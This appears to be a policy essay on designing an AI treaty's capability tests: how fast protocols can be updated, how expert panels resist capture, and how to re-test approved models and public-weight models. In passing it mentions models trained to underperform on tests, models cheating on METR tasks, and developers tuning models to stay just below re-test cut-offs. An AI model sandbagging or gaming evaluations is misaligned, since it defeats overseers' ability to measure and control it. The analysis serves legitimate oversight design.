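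The recent pace of AI progress is in dispute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November that found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, citing OpenAI internal data in which the horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October. Both could be right. Treaty tests, like benchmarks, would consist of well-defined, checkable tasks, so the benchmark trend is the better guide to when a test would need replacing. Naam's evidence is more useful for judging how dangerous the models are in the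 meantime.

### Update times in the existing regimes

The table compares the legal minimum time for a treaty update with the time updates actually took. Not all the times are counted from the same event, because several regimes have no formal proposal to count from.

| Rule | Legal route | Shortest time under the rules | Time in practice | Who could block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety (SOLAS) | tacit acceptance | 18 months from adoption (2 years from proposal) | usually 18 to 24 months from adoption | over a third of the parties, or owners of half the world's tonnage |
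| Nuclear reporting lists | IAEA Board decision | 4 months from adoption | no change in 25 years | the Board, though the lack of a proposal was enough |
| Chemical schedules (Novichok) | simplified amendment | about 270 days | 600 days | one party could delay it, and the Conference could reject it |
| Ozone limits (HCFCs, 2007) | adjustment | about 12 months | about 14 months | over a third of voters, or half of either country group |
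| New ozone-treaty gases (HFCs) | amendment with ratification | none fixed | almost 10 years | each party for itself, by not ratifying |
| Emissions inventory manual | decision by consensus | none fixed | 9 years from publication, for developed countries | any party |
| Car CO2 test (WLTP) | UN rule, then EU regulation | none fixed | 10 years from the decision to write it | any country voting at the UN stage |
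| OPCW proficiency-test documents | reissue by staff | none fixed | revised in 2024 and 2025 | no single state |
| Test ban inspection manual | conference approval | impossible before entry into force | still a draft after 30 years | any delegation, in practice |
| American estimates of Soviet yields | each side's own formula | none | several revisions in a decade | nobody outside the government |
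| EU threshold for AI models | delegated act | under 3 months from adoption | apparently never used | Parliament or the Council |
| EU AI standards | harmonised standard | none fixed | almost 3½ years | standards bodies' members, or the Commission |

The minimum time for the Novichok amendment is calculated as if the OPCW's Director-General and Council acted at once and kept the default waiting periods. The Council could shorten the last of these periods.

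If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, it would double about five times in the 600 days the Novichok change took, a roughly 32-fold increase. With METR's 89-day doubling time, it would grow more than a hundredfold, and with the 196-day figure, about eightfold. In the 14 months the HCFC adjustment took, a four-month doubling time would still produce an elevenfold increase.

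These multiples describe new models rather than what testers learn about one model, so they do not show how wrong an old test would be. An old test can still show that a much stronger model is over the red line. The important figure is how long a model could be over the line while the test shows it under.

AISI's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a treaty forbids models with an 80 percent hacking horizon of eight hours, but its annex allows only 2.5 million tokens. The strongest models would measure about 2 hours and pass, although they reach 14 hours with the larger budget. If horizons double every four months, the measured figure needs eight months to reach the limit, by which time the horizon at the larger budget would be 56 hours. In general, the test misses dangerous models for a period equal to

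log2(how many times too low the test measures) × doubling time

For a sevenfold error this is 2.8 × 4, or about 11 months. An amendment that took 600 days would arrive after the old test had begun to catch the newest models. But by then developers could already have released the models that passed, and the gap would probably widen as newer models made better use of large budgets. The calculation also doesn't cover a model trained to underperform on the test, which an old protocol might never catch.

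### Legal waiting, politics and drafting

The treaty's waiting periods took up 270 of the 600 days, with 90 for objections and 180 before the change took effect. The Director-General and the Council took 90 days to examine the proposal, and the dispute with Russia added 240. The 600 days do not include the seven months that governments took to make the proposal.

The HCFC adjustment took 14 months, mostly because of two six-month legal waiting periods. The car test took seven years to write and three more to become binding in the EU, so drafting caused most of the delay. The inspection manual is unfinished mostly for political reasons. The inventory manual was delayed both by negotiations between governments and by the wait for new reporting software. None of these explanations fits the nuclear lists, because a four-month procedure was available and nobody used it.

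The legal waiting period is the easiest delay to cut because negotiators set it themselves. States need months before a chemical listing takes effect because they may have to change laws and collect declarations from industry. A new token budget for tests requires neither. Making five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, at the average cost per run that AISI reported. Developers would still need notice, but weeks might be enough.

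A laboratory can raise a test's token limit in an afternoon, but adding new tasks takes months. METR published its first set of tasks in March 2025 and the revised set in January 2026, and all 73 added tasks came from a collection it already had. An annex could therefore let a technical body change settings quickly and allow more time for new tasks. This would not remove political disagreement over making tests stronger.

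### Protocols that bind before governments confirm them

States can already agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. An AI treaty could treat updates the same way, with a new protocol taking effect as soon as the technical body adopted it and governments voting on it later. The emergency power in MIRI's draft works this way but lapses after 30 days unless confirmed. If the ordinary procedure took 360 days, like the undisputed Novichok route, the old test would be back in force for most of a year. To avoid that gap, a provisional protocol would have to last at least as long as the procedure for replacing it.

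Governments would object that staff were making law without their consent. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) found that treaties with very unequal members are less likely to have amendment procedures, and that the procedures they do have tend to protect each state's control. An AI treaty would probably have very unequal members. Staff who wrote a protocol in the same week as a discovery might also get it wrong. METR's specialists had direct access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still would not vouch for any of their three figures.

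Failing a test under a new protocol could lead to a suspension and a repeat test before any finding of breach. The protocol could also stay in force unless a majority rejected it, so that a reluctant government gained nothing by stalling. These rules would not satisfy a government that wanted a veto, and a developer would bear the cost of the suspension if the test turned out to be faulty.

### Fixed dates for new editions

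A treaty could instead require new editions on a fixed schedule. The OPCW's staff reissued their proficiency-test documents each April for two years running, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol must assess their controls at least every four years. For AI, four years would be far too long. If editions appeared every six months and took effect two months after adoption, the test in force would be at most eight months old, or two doublings behind. With yearly editions and six months' notice, it could be 18 months old, or four and a half doublings behind.

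Discoveries can come between scheduled updates, and developers could rush out models just before a new edition. The treaty could limit the rush by requiring early publication of each draft and applying the new edition to models already in use after a short grace period. A scheduled review also helps with the problem that left the nuclear lists unchanged, because no government has to make the awkward first proposal. The schedule has to cover the decision to adopt each edition as well as the drafting, or finished editions could accumulate without ever becoming binding, as happened with the inventory manual.

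### Requiring the best published method

A treaty could also copy the EU code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. This wording would not need amending when methods improve, but it would leave testers to argue about which method is best, and a developer that failed a test could claim that the tester had used an unproven method.

The parties could reduce the argument by defining a search procedure instead of a standard. Testers would have to try every method on a public register, add an automated search like the one in *Self-Harness* with a stated budget, and use the highest score. But the highest of many scores is biased upwards. If ten harnesses all give a model a true success rate of 50 percent, and testers try each on a separate set of 50 questions, the best score will average about 61 percent by luck alone. Testers would therefore have to choose the harness on one set of questions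 and score the model on another, much as the network's guide recommends.

Developers could still keep their best methods off the register, so the treaty might also require them to disclose the settings they use for their own products and research. They would resist, since those settings are worth money, and inspectors would have trouble showing that a developer had withheld any.

### Margins for gains still to come

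The parties could also set the test threshold below the danger they want to prevent, to allow for what testers have not yet found. Because each new model gets its own test, the margin only has to cover what people might still get out of the tested model before its next test. A margin that covered 32-fold growth would be unreasonably large. With a red line at eight hours, it would put the threshold at 15 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scores four times that on METR's measure.

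The scaling results suggest a way to project a model's score at a larger budget than the one tested. McFadyen and colleagues measure how many points a model gains per tenfold increase in tokens near the end of its budget, and take a gain of less than one point as a sign that the curve is flattening. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" for the same purpose, and on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of the tasks at 50 million tokens and is gaining 10 points per tenfold increase. If the treaty assumes an attacker who can spend 100 times as much, or about $1,000 per attempt at the cost AISI reported, the projected score is 60 percent, so the model would fail a 50 percent threshold that it appeared to pass.

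Such projections can be wrong, because a curve may flatten soon after the last measurement, and the gain on BOTS v1 did not follow spending at all. Developers would reasonably object to losing a model because of a projection. Inspectors could instead use the projection to choose which models to test with the larger budget, and judge breaches only by the measured results. The larger budget would cost 100 times as much per attempt, or about $355,000 for five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks, which is small compared with the value of a leading model. The margin would still cover only gains from spending more, not gains from a harness that reached information the old one could never find, so a treaty that relied on margins would still need a quick way to change the protocol.

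## Membership, independence and capture of a technical body

If experts can change a testing protocol within weeks, governments will want to know who the experts are. Capture means that a body set up to serve all the parties to an agreement comes to serve the companies it regulates, or one powerful state. It can happen without bribery, for example if a panel relies on one company for its data, or if most of its members have worked for the same few employers and share those employers' idea of a reasonable test. Industry experts can sit on a panel without capturing it, as long as they do not move its decisions away from what the evidence supports. Outsiders can seldom judge whether they have done so without knowing who the members are and where they disagreed.

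### How three bodies choose their members

TEAP, the Montreal Protocol's panel on substitutes, follows rules the parties adopted in 2012 in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*. Governments nominate its members, and the annual meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half should come from developing countries. Members serve as individuals, take no instructions from governments or employers, and may not be current representatives of a party.

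Governments also nominate candidates for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, but the Director-General chooses the members after consulting the member states. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), members may come from universities, chemical companies, and defence or military organisations. They serve as independent experts for three-year terms, with at most two terms in a row.

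JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, is much larger and more open to companies. Experts join through their country's standards body, which usually charges a membership fee. The national bodies vote on drafts. Four EU-funded organisations represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, but they have no vote.

| | TEAP | Scientific Advisory Board | JTC 21 |
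|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 to 22 | 25 | 200 to 300 or more |
| Who chooses members | the parties' meeting | the Director-General | national standards bodies |
| Conflicts of interest | yearly disclosure, and exclusion from a topic if necessary | disclosure to the Director-General, who may ask a member to drop the activity or leave | companies may help write standards for their own products |
| Disagreement | reports must reflect minority views | reports must reflect minority views | national bodies vote |
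| What outsiders can learn | members' names, affiliations and expertise | final reports, though meetings are closed | no public list of members |

TEAP has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that a member's current interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair advantage. Members must disclose jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and any work advising a government on its policy. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. If talks fail, three quarters of the panel can exclude a full member from a defined area of work, though the panel may still ask that person questions.

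Members may keep an interest secret to protect national security, intellectual property or commercial confidentiality, but they must then stay out of discussions and decisions on related topics. This rule is sensible for refrigerants, but on an AI panel it could exclude the people who know most about elicitation, because their employers treat the best methods as trade secrets.

### The methyl bromide exemptions

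Developed countries were due to stop using the fumigant methyl bromide in 2005, except for critical uses. A government could request an exemption if losing it would cause significant market disruption and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A committee under TEAP reviewed the requests and recommended amounts, and the parties decided. For 2005 they allowed the United States critical uses equal to 35 percent of its 1991 consumption, partly from existing stocks. The ordinary limit for 2004 had been 30 percent, so American growers reached the phase-out date without a cut.

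Critics said that experts with industry ties had shaped the committee's advice. The sociologist Brian Gareau put more weight on trade in his 2013 book *From Precaution to Profit*, arguing that the exemptions protected the market position of American strawberry growers. Defenders replied that the committee needed people who knew the crops, because an alternative may work in one soil and climate and fail in another. They could also point out that the committee often recommended less than governments had asked for. American critical uses shrank to under 1 percent of the 1991 level by 2016.

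The size of the first exemptions is weak evidence of capture. The parties had made market disruption a criterion for exemptions, and growers held most of the data on what a change would cost them, so an unbiased committee might also have recommended large amounts. The US government also pressed for its growers in the later negotiations. To show that industry ties mattered, critics would need to compare the judgments of members with and without such ties, but a consensus report doesn't record individual judgments unless somebody dissents.

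The parties revised TEAP's disclosure rules in 2006, through UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19*, and adopted the recusal procedure in 2012. The 2012 decision does not mention methyl bromide, but it says it is essential for the panel to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict.

### The case for industry experts

Much of the literature on the ozone treaty credits industry experts with making TEAP's advice sound. Edward Parson argued in his 2003 history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, that the panel's technical committees succeeded because they brought in people from the industries concerned, who knew which substitutes worked. For example, fire-protection specialists worked out how far recycled halons, the gases in many fire-extinguishing systems, could cover essential needs. In 1992 the parties brought the end of halon production in developed countries forward to 1994, two years before the end date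 for CFCs.

Companies on the ozone committees also had opposing interests. Makers of substitutes gained if the panel found the old chemical unnecessary, while users of the old chemical wanted to avoid the cost of switching. Each side knew enough to challenge the other's claims. However, insiders wrote some of this literature. Stephen Andersen, who co-chaired TEAP for many years, also co-wrote the UN's history of the treaty.

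An AI panel would draw on an industry with fewer opposing interests. A company might welcome a stricter test that its rival's model failed, but it would expect its own next model to face the same test. The leading developers would therefore share an interest in a weak protocol, much as growers shared an interest in keeping methyl bromide. Security companies and independent evaluators might push for stricter testing, since they know the methods and would earn money from more thorough tests, but they are small and often work for the developers.

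### Counting companies in JTC 21

For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, tried to count the corporate members of JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they sat on the committee or whom others named as members. Of the 143 people it found, 55 percent worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

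The European Commission has given two replies that are hard to reconcile. In January 2025, it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry had the majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It put the membership above 200 but had no official breakdown. By February 2026, it had the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group chaired by the European Trade Union Confederation had sent to members (ETUC, 2025). The Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that, according to those results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives no response rate.

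Neither count is conclusive. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts. If it has 300, and all 143 identifications are right, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 26 and 78 percent. The two counts may also classify consultants differently. Without the consultancies, companies make up 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so both claims could be true if consultants described themselves as independent. But a consultant's clients may have an interest in the standard, and members do not have to name their clients publicly.

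The evidence on national committees is stronger, because a few of them publish their members. Industry holds more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and two of the 89 British members come from civil society. A multinational can also join the committee in every country where it has an office. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from different countries had raised their hands to make similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

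Headcounts do not show whether companies got the standards they wanted. American technology companies pushed the European committee to adopt an existing international standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the committee's editor for quality management. Other experts objected that the standard covered an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also rejected it, because it treats risk as a danger to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with danger to people. The companies lost, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. An AI developer could gain as much from delaying a stronger test by a year as from getting its text weakened.

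Secrecy makes capture harder to prove or disprove. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part, and the Commission says that even the internal list shows only which national body appointed each expert. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's efforts to be inclusive but found that important questions about transparency remained open. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with expertise the committee needs.

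### What is different about AI

Knowledge of how to make refrigerators without CFCs was spread over many firms and countries. A few companies in the United States and China probably have the best knowledge of how to elicit a frontier model's abilities, and they also hold the models. Outside evaluators therefore need permission to test an unreleased model, whereas an outside expert on a chemical can buy a sample.

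Even a well-funded technical body may not get permission to test a model before its release. Bloomberg calls Britain's AISI the best-funded government body of its kind, but Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it early access. The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, in a letter to a parliamentary committee quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

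Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

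Washington reversed the request after British lobbying, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change on 12 October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long the change would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology has to be realistic about whether any arrangement will last. He also said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

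Nothing in these reports suggests that AISI softened its findings to keep its access. But an evaluator that can lose access for any reason, or none, has a motive to avoid offending whoever grants it. Conflict-of-interest forms cannot reveal this kind of capture, since no member needs to have a financial interest. A treaty could make access a duty and treat a model as over the red line if its state refused access. That would remove the motive, but a government with a real military secret would have to expose it or lose the model, and might prefer not to join.

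Openness is the usual protection against capture, but it is more dangerous in AI testing because a published elicitation method can help attackers as well as inspectors. TEAP can publish how to replace a fumigant without this risk. The OPCW does face a similar risk, and its Board meets in closed session and signs secrecy agreements.

### Design choices and their costs

Governments could let experts advise and keep the decisions for themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, for example, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports to the parties, which then adopt adjustments that bind them all. This limits the damage a biased panel can do and makes it easier to accept employees of regulated companies as members, but it is slower. If the experts could instead put a new testing protocol into force provisionally, they would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than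 TEAP has.

As a compromise, the recusal rule would let developers' staff explain their methods and answer questions but require them to leave before the panel decided. The panel would then depend on their honesty, and a company could choose not to mention an important setting. Members from rival companies might notice the omission but might not want to point it out.

Former employees are an alternative, though many would still hold shares in a developer or hope to return to one. TEAP's rules cover only current interests, so a pending job application counts as a conflict but the possibility of applying for a job does not. An AI panel could require members to sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining a developer. Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a long waiting period would deter some of the best candidates.

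Balanced seats would guard against domination by one state. TEAP's half-and-half rule could be adapted to give the United States and China equal numbers of seats, with the remaining seats for other countries. Members would formally serve as individuals, but a member who needs a government security clearance to do the work is not fully independent of that government. Balance would not help if the two countries agreed, since both might prefer a test that their own companies can pass.

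Funding is an easier problem. The larger-budget hacking tests described earlier would cost about $355,000 per model, so testing 40 models a year would cost about $14 million, before salaries. Governments could pay that, but a state that paid most of it could threaten to stop, and members' contributions can fall short even when the sums are modest, as they have at the IPCC. A levy on developers that went into a common fund and gave them no say over who tested their models would be steadier. The panel's members also need independent funding. Experts in JTC 21 typically pay their own travel costs, which favours those with large employers, and the EU's grants to the four public-interest organisations, about €4.2 million a year in total, have to cover their work on every kind of standard.

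Published dissents would help governments see whether a consensus was real. Both TEAP and the OPCW's Board must record minority views, and a similar record on an AI panel would give critics the comparison that was missing in the methyl bromide dispute. But a state could encourage a friendly expert to dissent from every stronger test and then cite the disagreement as a reason to wait. Requiring dissenters to say what result would change their minds would make empty objections easier to recognise.

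Confidential annexes could hold the parts of a protocol that would help an attacker, while the public text described the type of method and its effect on scores. Outsiders would then have to trust the panel on the points where capture would do the most harm. Experts from rival states could check each other's work, as the OPCW's laboratories do, but in AI this would give each government the other's best methods for drawing hacking ability out of a model, and either might refuse. Publishing old annexes after a few years would allow a late check. Reuters reported that the scientists who called for an international containment body in October similarly said its register of security incidents should eventually become public.

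Voting rules could make it easier to strengthen a test than to weaken one. Suppose a panel of 20 had six members from the United States, six from China and eight from other countries, and that the US members voted together, as did the Chinese members.

| Change | Votes needed | One large group alone | Both large groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter test | 11 | cannot force or block it | can force or block it |
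| Weaker test | 14 | cannot force or block it | can block it but not force it |

The staff could decide which rule applied by running models from several countries under the old and new tests and checking whether the scores rose. The main weakness is that one large group and five allies could adopt a test because a rival's model would fail it. The panel could reduce this risk by voting before the staff revealed the results for individual models, although each government could probably test its own companies' models privately.

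The rule could also lock in mistakes. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose more than 20-fold when METR counted cheating as success instead of failure. Eleven members could adopt that scoring method as the stricter test, and seven votes would then be enough to keep it even if harmless models turned out to fail. As a remedy, eleven votes could be enough to correct a scoring error that two outside laboratories had confirmed. But developers would then call every unwelcome result a scoring error, and the laboratories would need as much protection from capture as the panel.

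## Re-testing AI models after a protocol changes

Once a panel adopts a stronger test, the parties have to decide what happens to the models that passed the old one. By then customers may depend on them, and some developers may have published the weights, so anyone can run a copy. Other regimes had easier versions of this problem. Drivers in the EU could keep cars approved under the old emissions test, and climate statisticians can recalculate old inventories from records. An AI model that passed the old test may have been over the red line all along, and usually the only way to find out is to test it again with a better harness.

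### How AI measurers rescored old models

AI testers have already had to choose which models to re-test after revising a test. In January 2026, METR added tasks to its set of software tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, models could easily cheat or the scoring had errors. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed a different tool set-up, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

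GPT-5's estimated 50 percent time horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old tasks to 214 on the new ones, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a treaty had banned models with horizons above three hours, GPT-5 would have passed the old test and failed the new one.

When METR changed its test tasks, it also changed the software that runs them, so it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems to separate the two effects. Under the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by about a third, GPT-4o's fell by about a third, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. Much of this may be chance, since METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3.

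In March 2026, using only stored results, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves slightly too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The strongest models' estimates changed most because their horizons were near the upper end of the task lengths, where there were few tasks to constrain the curve.

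According to the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 would have performed strictly better if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, yet its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. If a treaty limited the horizon to ten hours, a developer could therefore pass by making its model more reliable at very short tasks.

ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April 2026, three weeks after launch. To score a model on a level, ARC Prize divides the human action count by the model's and squares the result, up to a cap. The human count originally came from the second-best player, who might have been lucky. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it now comes from the median player. ARC Prize also raised the cap from 100 to 115 percent, so that one poor level would no longer spoil an excellent run. If the second-best player needed 10 actions,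 the median player 15 and the model 30, the model's score on that level would rise from 11 to 25 percent without a new run.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives those from the revised April edition. ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
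|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 percent | 0.50 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 percent | 0.40 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 percent | 0.20 percent |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 percent | 0.10 percent |

Opus 4.6 rose from third place to first. The score differences are tiny, but they show how hard it is to trace a change to its cause. Neither of the two scoring changes could lower a score, so something else, perhaps a new run, must explain GPT-5.4's fall. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), 15 games also got new versions that day. A treaty body would do better to change one thing at a time, or to run a comparison like METR's.

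The largest correction was to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42 percent of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

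*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35 to 72.5 percent. The article combines figures from several sources, so the comparison is rough, but the errors had evidently caused the benchmark to reject many correct answers. Under a treaty with a 50 percent limit, inspectors would have spent a month enforcing a test they knew was faulty, and GPT-5.5 would have become illegal once the test was corrected.

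Epoch AI had made smaller repairs before. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that it fixed in January 2026. One had an error in its grading program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. The other had an error in the question itself, so Epoch reran the corrected question, but only on models that had scored above 10 percent on the hardest tier. When Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, it also reran only a selection of recent strong models.

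A research group can reasonably skip weak models, since they rarely change a ranking or a trend. A treaty inspector's main concern, however, is a model that scored badly under the old test and does far better under the new one.

### What existing rules require

Under Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, the compliance deadline for AI already on the market depends on the type of AI. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains the text as amended in 2026. The first row of the table comes from *Article 111*, an annotated guide to the article, and the second from another annotated copy.

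| Already on the market | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Anything used for a prohibited practice | immediate compliance |
| Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text, from before 2 August 2026 | marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models from before 2 August 2025 | compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems from before the new duties apply | compliance only after a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |

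The last row is a form of grandfathering, in which something approved under old rules stays approved after the rules change. General-purpose models have a deadline instead. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that modified versions of those models also have until 2027 to comply if they too reached the market before August 2025. The law firm calls this sensible because compliance takes time. A treaty would also need a rule for modifications made after its cut-off date, or a developer could keep improving an old model under the old test.

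These dates concern legal duties and do not depend on how well testers elicit a model's abilities. The EU's code of practice comes closer to addressing this problem. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget, a serious incident and a material improvement in evaluation methods. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months unless the model hasn't changed since the last update. This exception seems to apply even if testers have become better at eliciting the unchanged model's abilities, so only the general duty could require an update.

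AI companies have set themselves similar triggers. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets no fixed interval but covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights. All three companies have rewritten their frameworks at least once and can do so again, so these figures are better evidence of what developers have thought workable than of what binds them.

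### Ten approved models under a new protocol

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that scores 50 percent or more on a hacking test. Ten models scored below that limit under the old protocol. The right-hand column shows what each would score under the new protocol, which nobody knows until the model is re-tested.

| Model | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 71 |
| B | 45 | 58 |
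| C | 41 | 49 |
| D | 38 | 55 |
| E | 34 | 44 |
| F | 30 | 36 |
| G | 26 | 52 |
| H | 20 | 27 |
| I | 12 | 15 |
| J | 6 | 8 |

Models A, B, D and G are over the red line. The next table compares five rules for finding them. The fourth rule assumes that developers have started offering A, F and G with a new harness. The last assumes that inspectors test B, E and I and estimate the rest. Costs are based on the earlier figure of about $355,000 per test with a very large token budget.

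| Rule | New tests | Cost | Caught | Missed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 0 | none | none | A, B, D, G | none |
| Deadline for every model | 10 | $3.55 million | A, B, D, G | none | none |
| Re-test only old scores of 35 or more | 4 | $1.42 million | A, B, D | G | none |
| Re-test after a trigger | 3 | $1.07 million | A, G | B, D | none |
| Bridging factor from a sample | 3 | $1.07 million | A, B | D, G | C |

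Grandfathering requires no extra work from inspectors and lets customers rely on an approval, but it also rewards developers for releasing models just before a new edition of the protocol. The resulting harm decreases over time for models that run only on their developers' computers, because companies retire old models, as METR found when it wanted to measure them again. The harm persists if a state or a thief keeps a copy of the model.

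A deadline for every model leaves the smallest risk, but developers would gain by waiting until the last day. Such a deadline would also strain testers. According to METR, one time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, so a single team would need at least 10 to 20 weeks for all ten models. Inspectors could start with the most widely used models and those with the highest old scores, and skip any that developers had withdrawn. Models awaiting tests could keep running under declared conditions, much as chemical laboratories continued existing work with Novichok agents.

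In January, Epoch tested only the models near the threshold, with a very low cut-off. This approach misses G, which gained an unusual amount from the new harness. It would also give developers a reason to train their models to score safely below the cut-off. Adding a random sample of the other models would weaken that incentive, though not by much. If inspectors drew two of the remaining six, they would have a one-in-three chance of finding G.

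Re-testing on a trigger costs money only when something has changed, but the developer usually knows about the change first. OpenAI published the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, to 38.3 percent, only after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record there. The new score was well above Opus 5's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then accepted such settings if they were general-purpose and available to all customers. Under a red line, no developer would volunteer such a result, and some might forbid customers to publish it. Outsiders therefore need to be able to use the trigger too. Alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel already work this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) calls them "qualified alerts".

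The bridging factor is the sample's total new score divided by its total old score. B, E and I scored 91 points in total before and 117 after, a factor of about 1.29. Multiplying C's old score by this factor gives 53, so C would fail although its real score is 49. D would pass with a real score of 55 because its estimate is 49. Companies with a model in the sample could also distort the factor for everyone, as carmakers did with theirs in 2020. In METR's comparison of its two systems, the factor for five models ranged from 0.65 to 1.34. The factor is useful for deciding which models to test first, but it is too crude to justify banning one.

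With only ten models, I think a re-testing deadline for all of them is best. The extra $2 million or so is trivial compared with the value of a leading model, and nobody has to guess which model will surprise the testers. Triggers could then prompt re-tests between editions. If a treaty covered hundreds of models, it would need to use old scores and random draws to choose which ones to re-test.

### Models whose weights are public

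Suppose model G's developer has published its weights. If G fails the new test, a government can order websites to remove the files and forbid companies from offering the model as a service. That reduces the number of casual users, but nobody can recall or count the copies already downloaded, and anyone who has one can keep running it, remove its safeguards and fine-tune it further.

The test before release therefore has to be more cautious for a model with public weights. A hosted model needs a safety margin that lasts until its next test, but inspectors could not enforce a later test on public weights, so the margin has to cover everything people might ever get out of the model. Allowing only for the sevenfold gain that AISI found from a larger token budget would lower an eight-hour red line to a little over an hour for public weights, leaving no room for gains from better harnesses or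 further training.

A treaty could instead delay the publication of model weights. Developers would first offer a model as a service and could publish its weights only after it had passed two consecutive editions of the protocol, with testers free to fine-tune it. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on open models, favour companies that never planned to publish, and hold back some harmless models. But if inspectors made a mistake during the delay, they could still switch the model off.

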